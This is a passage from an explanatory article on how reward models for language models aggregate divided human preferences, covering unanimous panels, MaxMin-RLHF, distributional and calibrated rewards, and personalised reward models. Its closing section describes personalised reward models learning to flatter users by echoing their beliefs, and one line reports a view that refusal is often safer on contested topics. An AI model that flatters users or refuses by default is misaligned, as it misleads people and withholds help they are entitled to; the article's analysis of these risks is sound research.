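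In the divided population from earlier, half the people choose A 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A perfect model would predict that a random person asked twice picks A both times with probability (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, and A then B with probability 0.09. These add up to the vote share, 0.50. The variance in people's chances of choosing A is 0.41 − 0.50² = 0.16, the same value that asking everyone twice would give. A further formula converts this into an estimate of V. However, the method only works if the model correctly predicts answers to repeated questions, and its training data may contain no repeated questions.

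The correction also fails to account for a minority that feels more strongly than the majority, although it does account for how widely preferences vary. When the average gap is zero, σ″ is zero too, so the formula predicts an even vote whatever V is. It also becomes unreliable when differences are large. In the 70–30 example, where the average gap is −2.3 and V is 25.4, it predicts that the option wins 95% of the vote, but the actual share is 51%.

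In a test on an artificial problem with 40 possible responses and three groups who wanted different ones, standard DPO favoured a compromise, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average utility. Making the correction stronger than the theory prescribes brought the model even closer to the ideal.

### Learning only from unanimous panels

With more information about annotators, researchers can recover the average exactly, even in a lopsided population. Shirali and colleagues imagine dividing people into equally large types, whose members share the same preferences, and asking one person of each type about every pair. Their method keeps only the pairs on which all of them agree.

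Suppose there are two types of annotator, one preferring A by 3 points and the other preferring B by 1. If one annotator of each type compares A and B, then under the Bradley–Terry model both choose A with probability 0.953 × 0.269 = 0.256, and both choose B with probability 0.047 × 0.731 = 0.035. The ratio is 7.4, or e². The exponent, 2, is the sum of the two gaps (3 − 1), so dividing it by the number of types gives the average gap, 1.

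How often a panel splits depends on the individual gaps, not just their average. If both types preferred A by 1 point, the average gap would still be 1 and the ratio among unanimous panels would still be 7.4, but the panel would split 39% of the time, compared with 71% in the first case. A model that learns only the average can't represent the individual gaps.

Shirali and colleagues prove that this is a general limit. With more than three types of annotator, a loss function that trains a single model directly is certain to reach the right answer with unlimited data only if it gives no weight to any panel whose members disagree. A developer who wants to use all the labels has to accept an approximation or train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores.

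Unanimous panels can take an enormous number of labels to obtain. The 70–30 population is equivalent to ten equal types, seven that value the option at +1 and three at −10. A panel with one person of each type would unanimously reject the option about once in 10,000 attempts, when all seven supporters choose against their preference. It would unanimously accept it about once in 100 trillion. Unanimous panels would thus correctly show that the option's average utility is negative, but each one would take about 100,000 labels. The calculation also assumes that people choose against their preference exactly as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If they never did, no panel would be unanimous.

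In an experiment on Anthropic's data, the researchers simulated three types of annotator, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. A standard reward model agreed with the average on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the researchers redrew the three simulated choices for each pair until they matched, so they never had to discard a pair. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of unanimous labels but doesn't show whether it justifies the cost of collecting them.

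### What a dataset would have to record

| Method | Needed besides choices | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Sign estimator | Nothing | Preferences vary symmetrically around the average |
| Response times | Time taken for each choice | Everyone is equally cautious, and reading time is known |
| Paired labels | Which choices came from the same person | Preferences differ only moderately |
| Unanimous panels | A label from every type of person on each pair | The types are known, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model |

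The sign estimator works with any existing preference dataset, but a developer can't check its symmetry assumption using anonymous choices. Response times would be easy to record, but Echenique and colleagues note that standard datasets for training language models don't include them.

Information about annotators is more common. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) describes three public datasets. PRISM has demographic details and value profiles for its annotators, and Community Alignment has subgroup information, but Anthropic's dataset has no demographic or subgroup labels. Paired labels require only an anonymous code for each person, not demographics. The median annotator's comparisons yield 2,211 pairs of choices in Community Alignment and 171 in PRISM, so both datasets have plenty of data to estimate V.

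Unanimous panels are much harder to find. PRISM's participants rated responses in their own conversations, so different types of people seldom judged the same pair. Community Alignment includes prompts that many people judged, but a developer would still have to decide which types those people represent.

Imai and colleagues try to do without such records by using choices alone to estimate how much the strength of preferences varies. Their method improved results on PRISM, according to an AI judge, but it assumes that people share one idea of quality and differ only in how strongly they respond to it. That assumption fails in the 70–30 example, where the two groups want opposite things.

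The sign estimator, the response-time method and Shirali and colleagues' two corrections have not been tested on real people's choices between chatbot responses. The Community Alignment dataset would allow such a test for paired labels. A researcher could estimate V from each annotator's choices on different prompts, then compare the estimate with how people split on prompts that at least ten of them judged.

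## One reward for everyone, or several

Even a reward model that recovered the average preference perfectly would serve some people badly. In Shirali and colleagues' example, there are three equal groups, and one prefers long summaries, one short and one medium-length. The best single choice gives an average utility of 1.33. Giving each group its favourite length would raise the average to 3, because two groups would get 4 and the third would get 1. The gap exists because everyone receives the same response, so better estimates can't close it. That is a reason to ask whether reward models should aim for an average.

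### The case for a single average

Developers often have little choice but to use one policy for everyone, because their chatbot can't tell who is asking. Shirali and colleagues add that one policy may be preferable even when the system knows its users, if a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than taste. If 30% of users believed that a vaccine contained microchips, giving each group its favourite answer would mean telling those users something false. Separate reward models also cost more to train and store. The survey by Halpern and colleagues notes that a single reward has worked well on tasks where people largely agree.

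If everyone shares one reward, Shirali and colleagues' theorem supports using a weighted average rather than a rule that protects the worst-off person. Suppose Ana values response A at 4 and B at 1, while Ben values A at 0 and B at 1. The protective rule picks B, but it would pick A if both of Ben's values were 5 points higher, even though he would still prefer B by 1 point.

This argument is about what developers can learn from comparisons, though, not about fairness. It also covers only rules that combine people's values for one response at a time. A developer could instead measure how much each person gains over a fixed starting point, such as the original language model's typical response. Ben's extra 5 points would then cancel. But somebody has to choose the starting point, and that choice affects whom the rule protects.

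### Protecting the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) adopt the rule that the theorem excludes. They want a language model to maximise the utility of whichever group it serves worst.

Their method first sorts annotators into groups by their choices. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts that person's comparisons, retrains each model on its annotators' comparisons, and repeats the last two steps. Then, at each step of reinforcement learning, the algorithm finds the group whose reward model gives the language model's responses the lowest average score, and trains the language model towards that group's reward.

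To show why this might be needed, the researchers had GPT-4 play two groups of annotators with different preferences, then trained a single reward model on various mixtures of the two.

| Majority to minority in training | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the ratio of majority to minority data is 10:1, the model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than chance, presumably because the groups often want opposite things. Adding more data in the same ratio wouldn't help.

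The evidence that MaxMin training fixes this is weaker. In three experiments, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's responses to the original model's 54.5% to 60% of the time, whichever group it was simulating. A single reward trained on a 10:1 mixture scored only 45% to 46% for the minority. But the groups in the MaxMin experiments seem to have been equal in size, so a fairer comparison is with a single reward trained on a 1:1 mixture, which scored 52% to 54% for the same groups. The gain is then 2 to 8 percentage points, measured on only 50 prompts.

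Protecting the worst-off group does little harm to the other groups when their wishes are compatible. In a smaller test, 80% of simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin training produced reviews that were both positive and short.

When preferences conflict, the rule gives small groups a veto. In the earlier example, where 70% of people value an option at +1 and 30% at −10, it correctly rejects the option. It would also reject the option if only one person in 1,000 valued it at −10 and the rest at +1, although the average utility would then be about +0.99. Careless annotators could also cause problems if the sorting step grouped them together. A reward model trained on random choices gives every response nearly the same score, so their group might remain the lowest-scoring one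 however the language model behaved.

### Predicting a spread of scores

A developer who keeps one reward can still try to find out where it hides a conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that gives each response a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. The model treats a comparison as one random draw from each response's bell curve, with the higher draw winning. If the annotator chose A, the loss is

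$$-\ln \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the probability that a standard bell-curve draw falls below the value in brackets. If the means are 1 point apart, A's predicted chance of winning is 92% when both standard deviations are 0.5, and 64% when both are 2.

One pair of responses can't show whether a close vote comes from a small gap or a wide spread. Comparisons with other responses can help, because a response with a wide spread will sometimes lose to poor responses and sometimes beat excellent ones.

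To summarise a whole dataset, the researchers calculate the share of the variation in utility that the responses themselves explain:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average of } \sigma^2}$$

On Anthropic's data, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone. It fell to 0.53 when the researchers mixed the two without indicating which standard applied. A second version of the model, which predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 respectively. The exact figure therefore depends as much on the model's design as on the data, but r² was lowest for the mixed labels in both versions.

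Unlike uncertainty due to a small dataset, this spread may persist even with unlimited comparisons. However, it doesn't distinguish taste from noise, because the predicted spread also widens when people often misjudge a response.

Zhang and colleagues at New York University adapted the idea to find divided pairs. They trained on every annotator's label, used the strength of each preference, and took into account that someone who likes one response will probably like a similar one. Their best model, which predicted how annotators' ratings would be distributed from 1 to 5, reached the 65% mentioned earlier (an AUROC of 0.65) for telling divided pairs from agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, its AUROC was 0.16 higher than that of the best single-score model. A model trained with Siththaranjan and colleagues' original loss scored 0.57 and was also much worse at predicting which response people preferred.

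An AUROC of 0.65 is too low for automatic decisions but good enough for choosing examples for people to inspect. The researchers looked at the 50 prompts in WildBench, a test of chatbots, that their model rated most divisive. In 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and another 8 were unclear requests. A developer can tell from a wide spread that people may disagree, but not who wants what.

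### Several rewards in proportion

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward with a weighted set of rewards. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of rewards that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, for example, rewards with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. Developers can then train a separate language model with each reward.

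The algorithm trains the reward models in rounds. The first model learns from the vote shares, and the second learns from what the first got wrong. The algorithm then adjusts the weights and trains further models in the same way.

The set can be small. If a developer could pick k people at random and copy their preferences exactly, the average squared error in the vote shares would be at most 1/(4k), as in an opinion poll. Twenty-five people would be enough to keep the typical error to ten percentage points, however large the population. The paper proves that the required number grows in this way in general, although finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard.

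In tests on four datasets, two to four reward models were often enough to beat any single reward that declares an outright winner for each pair. Such a reward is easy to beat because it is wrong by 30 points on a pair that splits voters 70–30, while a single Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of 0.85 would predict the 70%. Halpern and colleagues look only at the order of the scores because it largely determines what a language model learns to write. Their experiment shows that a set of rewards can express disagreement, but not that it predicts vote shares better than a good pooled model.

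The method needs several votes on each pair but no annotator identities, so it can't determine which preferences the same people hold together. Suppose half of people want religious replies and half secular ones, and half want long replies and half short ones. One reward favouring long religious replies and another favouring short secular replies would match both splits. So would one favouring short religious replies and another favouring long secular replies.

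Noisy labels are also a problem. If everyone preferred A but chose B by mistake 20% of the time, a calibrated set of reward models would have to give B 20% of the weight. Five reward models, each wrong about a different fifth of the pairs, could be perfectly calibrated even though none of them represented anyone's preferences.

How much users gain from a set of rewards depends on how the developer uses it. If the system picks one of the rewards at random for each request, it will reproduce the variety of preferences in the population, but users may get somebody else's favourite. In the summary example, choosing one of the three lengths at random gives an average utility of 1.22, which is lower than the average from always writing long summaries. To reach an average of 3, the system has to match each user with the right reward, or show several responses and let the user choose. For highly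 contested topics, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population.

### Placing each user in a shared space

Personalised reward models do this matching from a user's own choices. Training a complete model on one person's comparisons would take far too many, so most methods assume that people judge the same few qualities and differ in how much weight they give them. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, writes user i's score for response a as

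$$r_i(a) = \lambda_{i1}\phi_1(a) + \lambda_{i2}\phi_2(a) + \dots + \lambda_{iJ}\phi_J(a)$$

All users share the same features φ, but each has their own weights λ. The features needn't match concepts we can name, though one might roughly measure detail and another warmth. With ten features, the model represents a user's taste as ten weights.

A larger dataset helps with only part of this. Everybody's comparisons improve the features and the estimate of the average weights, but mostly it is a user's own comparisons that show how that user differs from the average. The earlier variance formula gives an idea of how many are needed. Suppose the developer already knows the population's average leaning and the spread t of individual leanings, and combines this with n comparisons by a new user. The typical error in that user's estimated leaning is

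$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/t^2 + n/s^2}}$$

With s = 2 as before, this gives:

| Comparisons by the new user | Mild differences (t = 0.5) | Strong differences (t = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (assume the average) | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 15 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 67 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Fifteen comparisons remove three-quarters of the error if people differ strongly, but little more than a quarter if they differ mildly. A developer who ignored the average and relied only on those 15 comparisons would get an error of 0.52, slightly more than the error from treating a mildly unusual user as average. Adding a million other users to the dataset wouldn't change any of these figures.

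### When a diverse population helps

A developer can learn the shared features only if users' tastes vary. Suppose everyone cared exactly twice as much about warmth as about detail. From their choices, the developer could learn that one combination but not the two qualities separately. That combination would be enough to serve these users, but not a newcomer who cared only about detail.

Kang tries to state exactly how much diversity is enough. Kang measures regret, the total utility lost over time when the system recommends something other than a user's best response. Users are diverse enough if their weights together cover every direction in which an error about the features could change somebody's best response. Kang proves that, with enough diversity, the total regret of a simple method that keeps refitting its model never exceeds a fixed limit. Without it, regret grows at least logarithmically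 with the number of interactions for a broad class of methods. The theorems cover a fixed set of users, so they don't establish how well the features would work for new users.

The proof that diversity is sufficient is more useful than the claim that it is necessary. Kang assumes that every user's best response beats the next best by at least a fixed margin in every situation the learner considers possible. Any error large enough to change a recommendation must then also change people's choices noticeably, so it will eventually show up in the data. The paper's result for data collected in advance reaches its fast rate under the same assumptions without requiring diversity. These assumptions seem to guarantee the diversity condition, in which case the lower bound never applies. The simulations can't settle this, because the one that tracked regret over time used a population that was already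 diverse.

### Guarantees for overlapping groups

Sometimes a developer knows something about a new user, such as their age or profession, but has none of their comparisons. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use this information to choose responses. This is difficult because people belong to several groups at once. Twenty yes-or-no traits produce over a million combinations, far too many to learn separately.

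The algorithm keeps one set of response probabilities for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the sets for their groups. After a user makes a comparison, the algorithm updates the probabilities for every group they belong to. Each user needs to supply only one comparison.

With enough users, the algorithm gives every group at once the best worst-case guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for a whole population. That guarantee is weak when people choose decisively. At β = 5, a group might get only about 40% of the average utility that its best fixed policy would provide. The guarantee is much stronger for groups whose members nearly all share a favourite response.

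The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users. Learning about a group that makes up 2% of users as accurately as one that makes up 20% takes ten times as many users overall. Collecting data from more people therefore helps small groups, provided the developer records who belongs to them. But group membership is only a rough guide to taste. Halpern and colleagues point out that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

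### Personalised against pooled, with real people

Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, trained the algorithms on those comparisons, and used other people's ratings to measure how well each of six overlapping groups did. One group contained everyone, and the others included coffee experts and people who work from home. The next table shows how much more utility the worst-served group could have had under its own best fixed policy.

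| Method | Worst group's distortion |
|---|---|
| Group-based | 1.08 |
| Pooled, same algorithm | 1.25 |
| Pooled, standard alternative | 1.28 |
| Every coffee equally often | 1.12 |

Pooled training raised the average for the whole population but left the worst-served group worse off than it would have been with no training. This is evidence for the pluralist objection to averaging. However, the researchers chose the groups partly because their preferences differed from the average, and the pooled methods were not Bradley–Terry reward models. The task, choosing between four coffees, was also much simpler than judging chatbot responses.

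For chatbots, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a test with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer first made 15 comparisons, which the system used to estimate that person's weights. They then made 15 more between GPT-4o's response and a version adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). But revising a response may improve it for everyone, so a better control would have been a response adapted to a different volunteer, or to the average of all 28.

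Kang cites less encouraging results from Rezk and colleagues (2025), in which models without personalisation often matched or beat personalised ones, both at predicting preferences and in the quality of the final responses. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), scores from reward models trained to judge personalised responses had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings. The human annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and the paper suggests that responses should ideally be judged by the user they are personalised for.

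Data of that kind is scarce. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares methods on several benchmarks, most of which have a history for each user but no labelled preferences. On the one group of datasets where methods with and without labelled preferences could be compared, the best method with them scored no higher than one without. This suggests that a user's past writing or activity could partly replace labelled preferences. But the score measured how closely the output's wording matched a reference text, not whether the user liked it.

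### Flattery, and noise mistaken for taste

A pooled reward model can already learn to reward agreement with a claim in the prompt. A personalised one can also learn what a user believes when the prompt doesn't mention it. If half of users support a policy and half oppose it, their preferences for hearing their own side tend to cancel out in pooled data, but a personalised model keeps both. In this case, averaging removes preferences that a developer may not want the model to learn. The test with 28 volunteers couldn't detect flattery, because flattery would also have raised the share of people who preferred the adapted response.

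Halpern and colleagues cite echo chambers, a risk of extreme personalisation, as one reason to use only a few rewards. A developer could also keep a common reward for truth and safety and personalise only matters such as length and tone. This would work for the gold and silver necklaces, where people mainly disagreed about how much to read. It's harder when the tone a user prefers means never being contradicted.

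Personalisation also gives up the averaging that makes pooled models robust to noise. Someone who doesn't care about length will still favour the longer answer, or the shorter one, in at least 11 of 15 comparisons about 12% of the time. Across ten independent traits that a person doesn't care about, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will show a leaning this strong by luck. Some choices may also be non-attitudes, which reflect no stable preference. Pulling each estimate towards the population average reduces the problem, but it also makes people with unusual tastes look more ordinary than they are. Repeating a few earlier pairs would help to distinguish stable preferences from noise, but would leave fewer comparisons to cover something new.
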